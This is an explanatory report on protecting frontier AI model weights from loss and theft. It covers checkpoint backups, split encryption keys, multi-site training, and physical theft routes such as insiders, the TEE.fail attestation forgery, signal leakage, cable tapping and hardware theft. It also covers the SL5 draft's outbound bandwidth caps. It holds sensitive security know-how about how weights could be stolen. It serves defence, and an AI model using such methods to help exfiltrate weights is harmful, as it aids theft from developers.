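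Google calls the share of training time that is useful "goodput". *Gemini* (2023) reports that keeping copies of the model's state in memory, instead of periodically saving it to storage, helped raise goodput from 85% to 97%. Goodput was 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 run, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Hardware problems interrupted that run several times an hour. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the software drops the affected group of chips and continues within tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacements used to take 10 minutes or more.

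| Run | Chips | Time between failures | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | About 16,000 | 3 hours | Over 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Several groups of 8,960 | Well under an hour | 93% |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 | Not reported | 97% |
| Meta, whole run restarts (2026) | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, one replica restarts (2026) | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

The ByteDance figure covers three months and comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Companies define useful time in slightly different ways, so small differences in the last column mean little.

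### Fast recovery needs the building

Much of this speed comes from keeping copies close to the chips. ByteDance's software backs up each machine's state on other machines in the cluster. Wan and colleagues found that it can do this after every training step using less than 0.9% of the run's time.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) goes further and keeps the state on the machine that failed. It cites data from 19 large ByteDance jobs in which 22.7% of failures needed only a restart on the same hardware. In the paper's own test on 64 GPUs, an existing system with backups in memory took 88 seconds to recover, of which 35 went to finishing setup and loading the checkpoint and 53 to repeating lost work. Across the paper's tests, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best such systems.

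None of these nearby copies would survive the loss of the whole site. An owner whose software recovers from dozens of failures a day may feel well protected, much as OVHcloud's customer in Strasbourg did before the fire, without ever having restored the run at another site.

### Moving a run to another site

To continue a training run after losing a site, the owner needs a full checkpoint stored far from that site. It contains the weights and the data kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into corrections to the weights. The weights take two bytes per parameter. Adam, a common optimizer, needs six times as much memory as the weights, according to Wan and colleagues. It keeps running averages of past corrections and usually a more precise copy of each weight. A full checkpoint therefore takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

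Sending 14 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 19 minutes. If the owner starts a new copy every hour, losing the site erases between 19 and 79 minutes of training. Sending only the weights would take under three minutes, but the optimizer would then have to rebuild its averages, which could set the run back somewhat. A site without a fast outside connection can use a courier. One 14-terabyte delivery a day moves as much data as a continuous 1.3-gigabit-per-second link, but the owner would lose a day or more of training if the site were destroyed.

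An off-site checkpoint preserves a training run's progress, but the developer still needs chips to finish the run. Suppose a disaster destroys a site on day 60 of a 90-day run, and the developer's only other free site is half as fast. With a checkpoint, the remaining 30 days of work take 60 days. Without one, the developer starts again and needs 180 days. A developer with no other site must rent one or wait for new chips, which may take months. Replacing a destroyed substation could take even longer.

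The second site also needs the training code, a record of which data the model has already seen, and the data itself. The 60 terabytes of text in the earlier example would take 80 minutes to copy over the same link, though video could take far longer. If the new site has a different number of chips, the software must divide the checkpoint among them differently. Wan and colleagues list mistakes in this step as one cause of stalled runs. A rehearsal would reveal most such problems, but it requires taking many chips away from paying work.

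The latest checkpoint may be corrupted. Salpekar and colleagues describe a faulty machine that corrupted 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion, and say that investigations of such errors took from several hours to several days. An off-site copy made in the meantime would contain the same damage, so the owner also has to keep and guard some older checkpoints.

### Each copy is a target

In the earlier example, each copy of the weights had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, so keeping three copies instead of one raised the chance of a theft to 5.9%. If each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed, keeping three copies at independent sites cuts the chance of losing them all to one in a million. The table also shows the case where a tenth of site losses come from common-cause failures that strike every site.

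| Copies | All lost, independent sites | All lost, a tenth of losses shared | At least one stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% | 5.9% |

When one event can destroy every copy, a second copy lowers the chance of total loss by about 0.9 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about 2. It is worth having if losing the model would be at least 2.2 times as bad as having it stolen. A third copy is worth having only if loss would be at least about 240 times as bad as theft. It is better to move the second copy out of reach of any event like the Gulf strikes, which destroyed data across a whole Amazon region, than to add a third.

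A developer bears nearly all of the harm from losing its only copy of the weights, but only a fraction of the harm from having a copy stolen. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to keep more unprotected copies than would be best for everyone.

The conflict is sharpest for unreleased models and for runs still in progress. A finished model that a company serves from a dozen sites already has a dozen live copies, so it is very unlikely to disappear. If each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen, there is already a 22% chance that someone steals at least one.

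### Encrypted backups and split keys

Encrypting each checkpoint before it leaves the training site eases the conflict, because a key of a few dozen bytes is easier to guard than 14 terabytes.

Splitting the key makes it harder both to steal and to lose. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To hide the number 7, the key's owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two can draw the line and find the 7. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that leaks no partial information.

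Now suppose the owner keeps one working copy and two encrypted backups at three independent sites, and splits the key so that any two of three shares restore it. Each share has a 2% chance of theft and a 1% chance of loss. The probability that a thief gets a backup and the two shares needed to decrypt it is about 0.005%. The total chance of theft is therefore barely above the 2% for the working copy, instead of 5.9% without encryption. The chance of losing the model permanently rises from one in a million to about four in a million, because the owner could lose two shares in the same year as the working copy.

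These figures depend on the key holders being independent. A state that can bribe or threaten one of them can probably do the same to another, so the shares should go to people in different places with different employers or chains of command. At its highest security level, RAND rules out any way to recover a lost key, which on a strict reading might forbid spare shares.

Split keys don't protect the working copy, which has to be readable inside the chips while they train. Restoring a backup is also risky, because the key holders must bring their shares together after a disaster, perhaps at an unfamiliar site, with managers pressing them to hurry. If someone has copied the encrypted file, changing the key later doesn't protect the stolen copy, because the old key still opens it.

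Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from deleting backups. If one administrator account controls all of them, an attacker who steals its password can delete every copy. The owner needs at least one backup that nobody can erase remotely, and a digital signature on each file to reveal tampering.

### Training at several sites

A developer can also spread the run over several sites, so that losing one site doesn't stop it. In ordinary training of a trillion-parameter model, each site must send 16 terabits after every step, as in the earlier example.

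Google has nevertheless trained frontier models this way. It trained both Gemini Ultra (2023) and the Gemini 2.5 models (2025) across several data centers that exchanged corrections at every step over its own network. Neither technical report gives the distance between the data centers. Meta's system for 100,000 GPUs also covers several buildings, but they are close together. Each replica stays inside one building because messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack.

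DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, makes training across distant sites practical by exchanging data rarely. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the difference between its old and new weights. The software averages the differences from all the sites, applies the result to the shared model and sends the updated model back. Exchanging every 24 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent to about a 24th. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that exchanging less often makes the averaging less effective, but cites work in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training for the same amount of computing. *DiLoCoX* (2025) adapts the approach to models with more than 100 billion parameters.

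Google's newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), divides the weights into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step while training continues. Shrinking each number from 16 bits to four raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but shrinking it to two bits raised the error by 32%. If 24 fragments and four-bit numbers also worked for a trillion-parameter model, each site would send about 167 gigabits per step. That would take 1.7 seconds over a 100-gigabit link, compared with the 20 seconds of one of Meta's steps.

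The largest test of this version in separate regions was much smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model in four parts of the United States over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as it would have in one data center and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. The technical paper calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning ordinary training between regions would have arranged more bandwidth. Models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. These results are encouraging, but frontier models may be a hundred times larger, and the tests don't prove that the method works at that scale.

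### When one site drops out

Ordinary training stops as soon as one site is lost, and the others have to reload a checkpoint. Gemini 2.5's software could continue without a failed group of chips, but this recovery was for localized faults, and about half of the lost computing time came from the rare cases when it failed. With Meta's replicas, the surviving buildings would still have the complete, current state of the run, so they could probably continue unless the lost building contained the services that coordinate them.

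Decoupled DiLoCo goes furthest toward tolerating such a loss. A central program, the synchronizer, combines updates from whichever groups of chips report in time, even if only one does. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a run with eight groups did useful work 88% of the time. Ordinary training did so 58% of the time if it could drop failed chips and, by Douillard's figures, 27% if it couldn't. The simulated failures hit chips at random, unlike those from a missile or a blackout, but training also continued in tests that removed whole groups. When a group comes back, it copies the weights and optimizer state from another group.

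The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, with one part for each group of chips, and the design assumes that each part keeps running when its group fails. A fire could destroy both if they are in the same building. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* keeps checkpoints as the fallback for extreme failures like this, so even a run at eight sites needs off-site copies of its central state.

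Permanently losing one of eight equal sites would slow the run by an eighth, stretching 45 remaining days to about 51. The surviving sites would also have to take over the lost site's share of the training data. How much the loss would harm the model in the meantime is uncertain. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes DiLoCo-style methods as robust when contributors drop in and out. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that sometimes missed an exchange. In a network with only 22,000 parameters, missing 2% of exchanges did no clear harm, but missing roughly a quarter raised the error by about 7% when the outages were short and 16% when they were long. In a 70-million-parameter language model, missing a fifth of the exchanges raised the error by only about 2%, though Reddy ran that test only once and only for early training.

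Weights are much harder to keep secret when several sites train the model than when one site stores an encrypted backup, because every training site needs a live copy. If each site has a 2% chance of theft per year, eight sites together have a 15% chance. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would confine each weight enclave to one building and send large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. It says that multi-site training "may prove infeasible" under these rules, but suggests, as a speculative example, that sites might exchange updates by drive once a day. If each training step takes 20 seconds, that is one exchange every 4,320 steps. Sites in Google's tests exchanged updates 180 times as often.

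A limit on outgoing data that is tight enough to slow a thief may also slow training across a developer's own sites, and this conflict is hard to avoid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the data that can leave a group of chips because this would keep the group out of a distributed training run while still letting it answer users' questions. A developer that fears theft more than delay would do better to train at one site and send encrypted checkpoints to another. Training at several sites at once makes more sense for a developer that expects to lose one and can't wait for new chips.

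## Physical routes to stealing model weights

A limit on outgoing data helps only when a thief sends the weights out over the network. Thieves may also reach weights through the staff, the chips, the equipment moving in and out of a site, and the fiber that connects it to other sites. Some of these routes lead to the whole model, while others yield only a password, a key or expensive hardware.

| What the attacker reaches | What it can expose | Plausible attackers | Main protection |
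|---|---|---|---|
| A person with access | The complete weights | Rivals, criminals, states | Few people with access, approval by two people |
| The computer hall | Drives, passwords, the internal network | Insiders, criminals, states | Escorts, searches, encrypted drives |
| A memory module or chip | Keys, false proof that a machine is secure | Skilled hobbyists (memory), states (chips) | Guarded machines, tamper-resistant hardware |
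| Leaking signals | Keys and passwords | Mainly states | Distance, shielding |
| Hardware in transit | New chips, a chance to tamper | Organized thieves, states | Escorts, inspection on arrival |
| Discarded hardware | Old copies of the weights | Anyone who obtains a drive | Encryption, shredding |
| Fiber between sites | Anything sent unencrypted | Mainly states | Encryption before data leaves the site |

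### People with access

An engineer who is allowed to read the weight files may be able to copy them. Both early leaks that RAND counts came from people with permission to use the models. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

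RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND also points out that a spy can recruit an employee by posing as someone who shares the employee's aims. For example, an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might give files to a supposed campaigner and never learn that the files went to a foreign state.

An insider can go unnoticed for a long time. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account over about a year. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, on charges that concerned designs and software rather than model weights.

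The simplest defense is to let fewer people copy the weights. Suppose each person who can copy them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of a leak is about 10% a year. With 50, it is 0.5%. If copying requires two of the 50 to cooperate and they decide independently, it falls to about 0.001%. The last figure is too low, because a spy who has recruited one employee can ask that person to suggest another.

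Most staff don't need the weight files because they can use the model through software that returns answers but never the weights. Emergency access is harder to restrict. RAND's experts were particularly worried about administrators and legal staff who hold keys to everything for emergencies, since some of them know little about security. Nevo proposes government help with screening staff and cites the rules for American nuclear plants as a precedent. Screening can find debts or a false résumé, but it can't predict who will later become angry with their employer.

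### Inside the computer hall

An intruder in the computer hall can take a drive or leave behind a small device that records passwords. RAND warns that encrypting the drives is not enough protection, because the device can stay in place until a legitimate user unlocks them. Attackers who posed as overnight cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, planted such devices in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. RAND reports that almost 12% of more than 20,000 data breaches published by American government bodies had some physical element.

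An AI accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a stolen server contains the model weights only if it has a drive with a saved copy. Storage drives are a better target than servers. The largest now hold more than 100 terabytes, enough for 50 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

Physical crime is risky for whoever commits it, but RAND notes that a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals. Guards, escorts, exit searches and a ban on personal devices make theft much harder for them. Locks and cameras also need protection from hackers. RAND describes a group that hacked the security camera company Verkada and could watch live video from its customers' buildings.

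These measures would not stop an army. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. An owner who fears a similar raid needs to be able to erase the site's encryption keys within seconds, preferably from somewhere the soldiers have not reached. The owner also needs a copy of the weights elsewhere, because erasing the keys would otherwise destroy the model.

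### Chips and memory modules

A developer that rents servers has to consider that the cloud company, or one of its employees, might steal its model weights. Confidential computing is meant to help prevent this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators and Intel processors. The hardware encrypts the server's main memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. It also encrypts the links between the processor and the accelerators, and among the accelerators.

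The developer needs proof that these protections are on before it sends the weights. The hardware provides this proof through attestation, in which it signs a report on the machine's configuration with a secret key. If the signature and configuration are correct, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights. This arrangement is secure only if nobody can forge the report.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers announced three attacks on confidential computing that required physical access to the server. WireTap and Battering RAM affected older servers, while TEE.fail also works on current servers with newer DDR5 memory. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected part of the machine.) In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered the key that signs Intel's attestations by observing the traffic between a processor and its memory. Intel's own checks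 rated the machine as fully up to date. The researchers also extracted signing keys from inside a protected AMD machine.

The researchers could use the Intel key to sign a false report for a machine with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran AI programs without protection while still passing the checks. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of a similar setup at around $170,000. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker also has to control the server's operating system. That would be difficult for a burglar but easy for a dishonest cloud operator.

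A developer who believed the forged report would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, and its operator could then copy the model. The researchers did not read weights out of an accelerator. Doing so would be much harder, because the accelerator's memory is sealed in the same package as the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that Nvidia's threat model, the list of attacks it tries to stop, excludes opening the package to get at that memory. RAND thinks skilled state attackers can defeat this kind of hardware protection.

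In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

How much the TEE.fail attack matters depends on the customer. Chuang and colleagues note that manufacturers designed confidential computing protections for data centers where the operator provides physical security, but many customers use them to avoid having to trust the operator. Some of the services the researchers broke belonged to blockchain networks that let strangers join with their own machines. A developer with its own guarded data center loses little, because confidential computing still helps against hackers, but one that rents servers from a company it doesn't trust loses most of the benefit.

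Owners of existing servers can't fix the problem with an update. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption with new microcode, the processor's updatable low-level instructions. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, AMD plans no firmware update either. Intel's earlier design had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, so Intel accepted weaker encryption in the newer one to cover up to a terabyte. AI needs the larger amount, so it can't use the earlier design.

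Customers have started to check where a server is as well as what it reports about itself. Some accept only machines in a known data center, and others keep a list of individual processors they trust. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to tie a protected machine to a particular data center. These checks would stop someone with a server in a garage, but customers would again have to trust the data center's staff.

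The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Experts still want the technology to improve. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Nevo wants the US government to help chip companies adopt anti-tamper technology, some of which the government has so far not shared.

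### Leaking signals

Computers give off radio waves, sound and heat, and their power use varies with the work they do. An attacker who measures these signals can sometimes infer what a machine is processing. American agencies, which have studied the problem since the Second World War, call it TEMPEST.

Many experts consider it infeasible to steal a whole model this way because the signals carry so little information. At 1,000 bits a second, 2 terabytes of weights would take about 500 years to extract, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only a quarter of a second. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps from a stolen backup drive.

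RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to recover decryption keys from outside the room. They measured a single computer, whereas a large data hall has thousands running at once with overlapping signals. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how practical such attacks are. The most plausible attacker is a state that can rent neighboring office space, so a campus in open country is safer from such attacks than a data center in a city. Shielded rooms offer further protection.

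Programs that share an accelerator can also leak information to each other. A developer can avoid this by never letting other customers use the machines that hold its weights.

### Stolen and discarded hardware

Since 2024, organized thieves have stolen a growing amount of AI equipment from trucks and warehouses in the United States. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes an NBC News investigation that put the losses at over $100 million since June 2026. In one case, a driver rammed the escort of a trailer bound for a data center campus in Georgia, and thieves then emptied the trailer of $13 million of equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* mentions a single loss of $38 million in Reno, Nevada.

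The security firm Overhaul has counted more than $150 million in losses since it began keeping records (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). The two totals cover different periods and probably include many of the same thefts. Overhaul also found that since 2024 the number of thefts has risen 34% and their total value more than 110%, so the average theft's value has grown by more than half.

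The thieves appear to want the hardware for resale. Overhaul's David Warrick attributes the thefts to high demand for memory chips and data center equipment, and export controls make smuggling chips to China or Russia more profitable. The thieves don't always know what they are taking. In September 2026 they stole two trailers from a self-driving truck company, one with Nvidia's logo on the side, and abandoned both after finding only sand.

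These thefts are not known to have exposed any weights. Equipment on its way to a construction site is new, so it holds no data to steal. But anyone who steals a model's weights also needs chips to run it, and a black market makes chips easier to get. If accelerators cost $40,000 each, including their share of the server, $100 million of stolen equipment would contain at most 2,500 of them. About 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a trillion-parameter model, so 2,500 could run about 100 copies. They would be little use for training a new frontier model, since Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 600 times as many.

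A state might prefer to alter a shipment and let it continue to its destination, so a shipment that goes missing and then turns up intact is particularly suspicious. In 2014 journalists published a National Security Agency (NSA) document describing how the agency intercepted network equipment in the mail, planted surveillance devices in it and sent it on to the buyer. Nevo wants the government to map the shipping routes of AI hardware and find where someone could tamper with it. Buyers can use sealed packaging and inspect what arrives, though a well-made implant may be very hard to find.

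Equipment that leaves a data center is more likely to contain weights than equipment on its way in, because a failed drive may still be readable. In 2022 the bank Morgan Stanley agreed to pay $35 million after it hired a moving company to dispose of thousands of drives, even though the company had no experience in destroying data. Some of the drives were sold on an auction website with customers' data still on them.

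Drives taken out of service are one of the cheapest routes to close. If the owner encrypts every drive from the start, destroying the key makes the contents unreadable even if the drive goes missing. Shredding the drive on site protects against mistakes with the keys. Owners also have to avoid returning failed drives to the manufacturer for a refund, which may mean paying more for a warranty that lets them keep the drives.

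### Tapping cables, from the Cold War to 2013

In the early 1970s, divers from the American submarine *Halibut* attached a recording device to a Soviet navy cable in the Sea of Okhotsk. Submarines returned for years to collect the tapes. The Soviet navy considered the cable safe because it lay in waters the Soviet Union controlled, and sent much of its traffic with little or no encryption. In 1980 Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, sold the secret to the Soviet Union for about $35,000, and the Soviets removed the device.

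That cable was copper, which gives off a detectable electric and magnetic field. A glass fiber lets out almost no light unless someone disturbs it, so tapping one on the deep seabed is much harder. Intercepting the data is easier on land, where the cable comes ashore or passes through a telecom company's building, and the company may be willing or legally required to help. In June 2013 The Guardian, using documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had tapped more than 200 fiber-optic cables and could process data from at least 46 at a time.

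That October, The Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ had also tapped the private links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. According to an NSA document, the agency had collected more than 181 million records in 30 days. Both companies had encrypted at least some of the traffic between their users and their data centers, but they had left data unencrypted on the fiber between their own buildings, which they assumed no outsider could read.

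Google, which had already begun to encrypt those links, sped up the work. Yahoo finished encrypting its own by the end of March 2014, and Microsoft promised to do the same. The largest cloud companies now routinely encrypt traffic between their data centers.

AI developers use the same kind of links to copy weights between sites. A tap on an unencrypted link of 100 gigabits per second could capture a trillion-parameter model in under three minutes. Tapping is mostly a method for states, which have the equipment and can pressure telecom companies, but a corrupt technician with access to the right room could also do it.

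### What encryption hides

Good encryption hides the contents of a transfer, but an observer can often still see how much data passes and when. If a site sends 14 terabytes every hour, an observer who guesses that these are checkpoints, at 14 bytes per parameter, can estimate that the model has about a trillion parameters. If the transfers stop, the training run has probably finished or failed. This information might help a rival, but leaking it is far less serious than losing the weights. Owners can hide the pattern by sending meaningless data in the gaps. Some equipment encrypts the entire optical signal, including the gaps, so the line always looks equally busy.

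An attacker can also record encrypted data now and hope to decrypt it later. Storing 2 terabytes costs very little, and a large quantum computer could break some key-exchange methods that are still widely used. Newer methods that should resist such computers are already available. Delay protects the owner of a model more than it protects diplomatic secrets, because a model loses much of its commercial value once better ones appear. But a model that can help someone build a weapon may still be dangerous years later.

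Encryption protects data only between the points where it is encrypted and decrypted. At either point, an attacker may be able to read the data or steal the key without breaking the encryption. The encryption equipment may also be compromised. For decades, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and weakened its products to read customers' messages.

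The location of the encryption equipment also matters. If a telecom company encrypts the data only when it reaches the landing station, anyone with access to the land route or the right equipment in the station may be able to read it. If the developer encrypts it inside the data center, an intruder at the landing station gets only encrypted data. The intruder could still measure the traffic, record it for later or cut it off, so the station remains a chokepoint even when it no longer gives access to the weights.

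### The public record of stolen weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks presumably don't count as theft because they came from people who had received the models legitimately. None of the equipment thefts of 2026 is known to have included model weights.

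The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because copying weights leaves the originals in place. According to RAND, capable state hackers often stay inside a network undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet to protect its reputation, or because the government asks it to during an investigation.

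The lack of confirmed thefts is strong evidence against theft only if thefts usually become public, and those by the most capable states probably don't. If three thefts had taken place and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that all three would stay secret would be 0.9³, or about 73%. If each had an 80% chance of becoming public, it would be under 1%. The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against theft by criminals, who would be likely to sell the model, publish it or demand a ransom.

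None of this shows that a secret theft has taken place. A state that wants a model's weights may also prefer to hack the developer from abroad, which puts none of its agents at risk of arrest. If weights turn up outside the company, the owner may not be able to tell how they got out. Hidden marks can help. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked model carried a watermark, and a developer could put a slightly different mark in each copy to identify the one that leaked. But this works only if the owner can examine the stolen copy, which may never happen if a state keeps it on its own computers.

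## Secure facilities and limits on outbound data

A developer may never discover that its weights were stolen, so it can't rely on responding after a theft. It can instead build a data center that weights can leave only very slowly, even if an attacker already controls some of the computers inside. The most detailed public design for such a data center is a draft standard from March 2026, which isolates the weights inside a guarded building and caps the speed of outgoing data. The cap is practical for a very large model with few users, but not for a mass-market chatbot or a training run spread over several sites.

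### The draft standard and its adversary

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began work in March 2025. About 100 people contribute to its technical work, including engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The group is now working on the next version and on cheaper ways to build to the standard, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training program MATS.

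Version 0.1 assumes an attacker in RAND's top class, OC5, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. These experts know techniques years ahead of public research and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The main intended user is a company that has almost automated its AI research. According to the draft, such a company would probably get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make it easier to take the model off the internet.

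The draft covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

### From the fence to the weights

The outer layers are a fence, access controls on the building, and controlled areas around the protected rooms. Each gives guards another chance to detect an intruder. The draft calls the protected rooms Red Zones and bases them on ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for rooms where staff handle highly classified material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken shell that muffles speech, with no gaps around pipes or ducts. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them.

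ICD 705 gives guards 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if the secrets are locked in approved containers, and five if they are not. A server can't run a model while locked in one of these containers, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply to a working data center. A remote campus would therefore need its own response force.

Shielding keeps radio signals inside the room, and special power equipment stops outsiders learning anything by monitoring the electricity supply. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. They enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind them. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including equipment suppliers, needs a constant escort who logs what they do.

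The computers in the Red Zones share a network with no outside connections. The weight enclave inside that network holds the systems that train the protected model, run it or study its internal workings. Those systems run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, so engineers can't try out quick changes there. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the top tier.

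Existing chips don't meet all the requirements. The draft requires each accelerator to protect its own memory even if an attacker controls the rest of the server, but Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators partly depend on the server's main processor for this. New chip features take years to develop, so AI companies would have to ask for them long before they need them.

Ordinary practice has been much looser. In May 2025 Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

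### How long 2 terabytes take to leave

The outbound bandwidth limit is meant to work even if the other protections fail and nobody notices. Because the cap is in hardware, an attacker who takes over the software still can't send data any faster. If the weights contain W bits and the limit is B bits per second, the theft takes at least

t = W / B

A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table also shows how much ordinary text could leave at each speed, assuming four bytes per token.

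| Outbound limit | Time for the weights to leave | Text that could leave in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 27 trillion tokens |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2.7 trillion tokens |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 270 billion tokens |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 2.7 billion tokens |

Under the draft, each company would set its own limit on outbound data based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. To make a theft take at least a year, a company would need a limit of about 500 kilobits per second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

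The delay gives defenders time to notice the theft, and a thief who tries to avoid detection needs even longer. With outbound capacity of 1 megabit per second, a thief who used only a tenth of it would need five years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

### What the site can still send

The limit works only if the weights are much larger than anything the site needs to send out, which is often true when the site sends out text. At 1 megabit per second, a site could send about 310 answers at once, each at 100 tokens per second, which might be enough for a research team.

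That rate is far too low for a popular product. Serving the million readers in the earlier example takes 3.2 gigabits per second, and at that speed someone could copy the weights out in 83 minutes. Images and video would need far more bandwidth. The draft acknowledges that a company in this position needs other controls. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company could serve users at all under SL5.

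A company can lower the limit on outbound data by doing more of the work inside the enclave. Suppose 1,000 AI agents there each write 100 tokens per second for researchers outside. They need 3.2 megabits per second, and at that rate a thief could send out the weights in 58 days. If 90% of the tokens are intermediate reasoning, the enclave can remove them and send only the conclusions. The limit can then be ten times lower, and a theft would take 19 months. Safety staff would have to read the reasoning inside the enclave.

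### Compression, partial theft and imitation

A thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Compressing the weights by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model somewhat less accurate but cuts the time needed to steal it at 1 megabit per second from 185 days to 46. The ban on unapproved code should stop an intruder from doing this inside the enclave. But many developers make compressed versions themselves because they are cheaper to run, so a company should base its outbound data limit on the size of the smallest version worth stealing.

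The margin can also shrink if the thief already has part of the model. A developer may build a new model by adjusting an older one that has leaked or that anyone can download. If the changes are 1% of the size of the full weights, the thief could send them out in 44 hours.

Extra copies cause a similar problem. If eight enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 1-megabit limit, an attacker inside all of them could take an eighth of the model from each and finish in 23 days. A company with several enclaves should set one limit on their combined outbound data.

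Someone who can't get the weights may train an imitation on the model's answers, a method called distillation. At 1 megabit per second, a site can send out 500 billion tokens of training material in 185 days. For this reason, the draft lists the model's outputs among the things to protect. A company can restrict who sees these outputs, but a bandwidth limit applies equally to answers sent to researchers and to spies.

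Limits on outbound data also do not protect research ideas, which can fit on a single page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that protecting such ideas from capable states could require restrictions on employees' travel, communication and remote work. Those restrictions would affect far more people than a weight enclave.

### Links between buildings

The isolated network can cover several buildings, including an office in a city, if they all meet the same rules. An engineer in a San Francisco office could then work with a model in a distant data center without connecting either site to the internet.

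Data traveling between buildings must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one must still get past the other. If each device has a 5% chance of a flaw that the attacker can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If a tenth of the flaws affect both devices, perhaps because both manufacturers use the same faulty chip, the chance rises to about 0.7%, which is still far below the 5% for a single device.

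Each device must meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption equipment. According to the draft, government agencies and their contractors can get better, NSA-certified devices, which may be preferable if the government cooperates.

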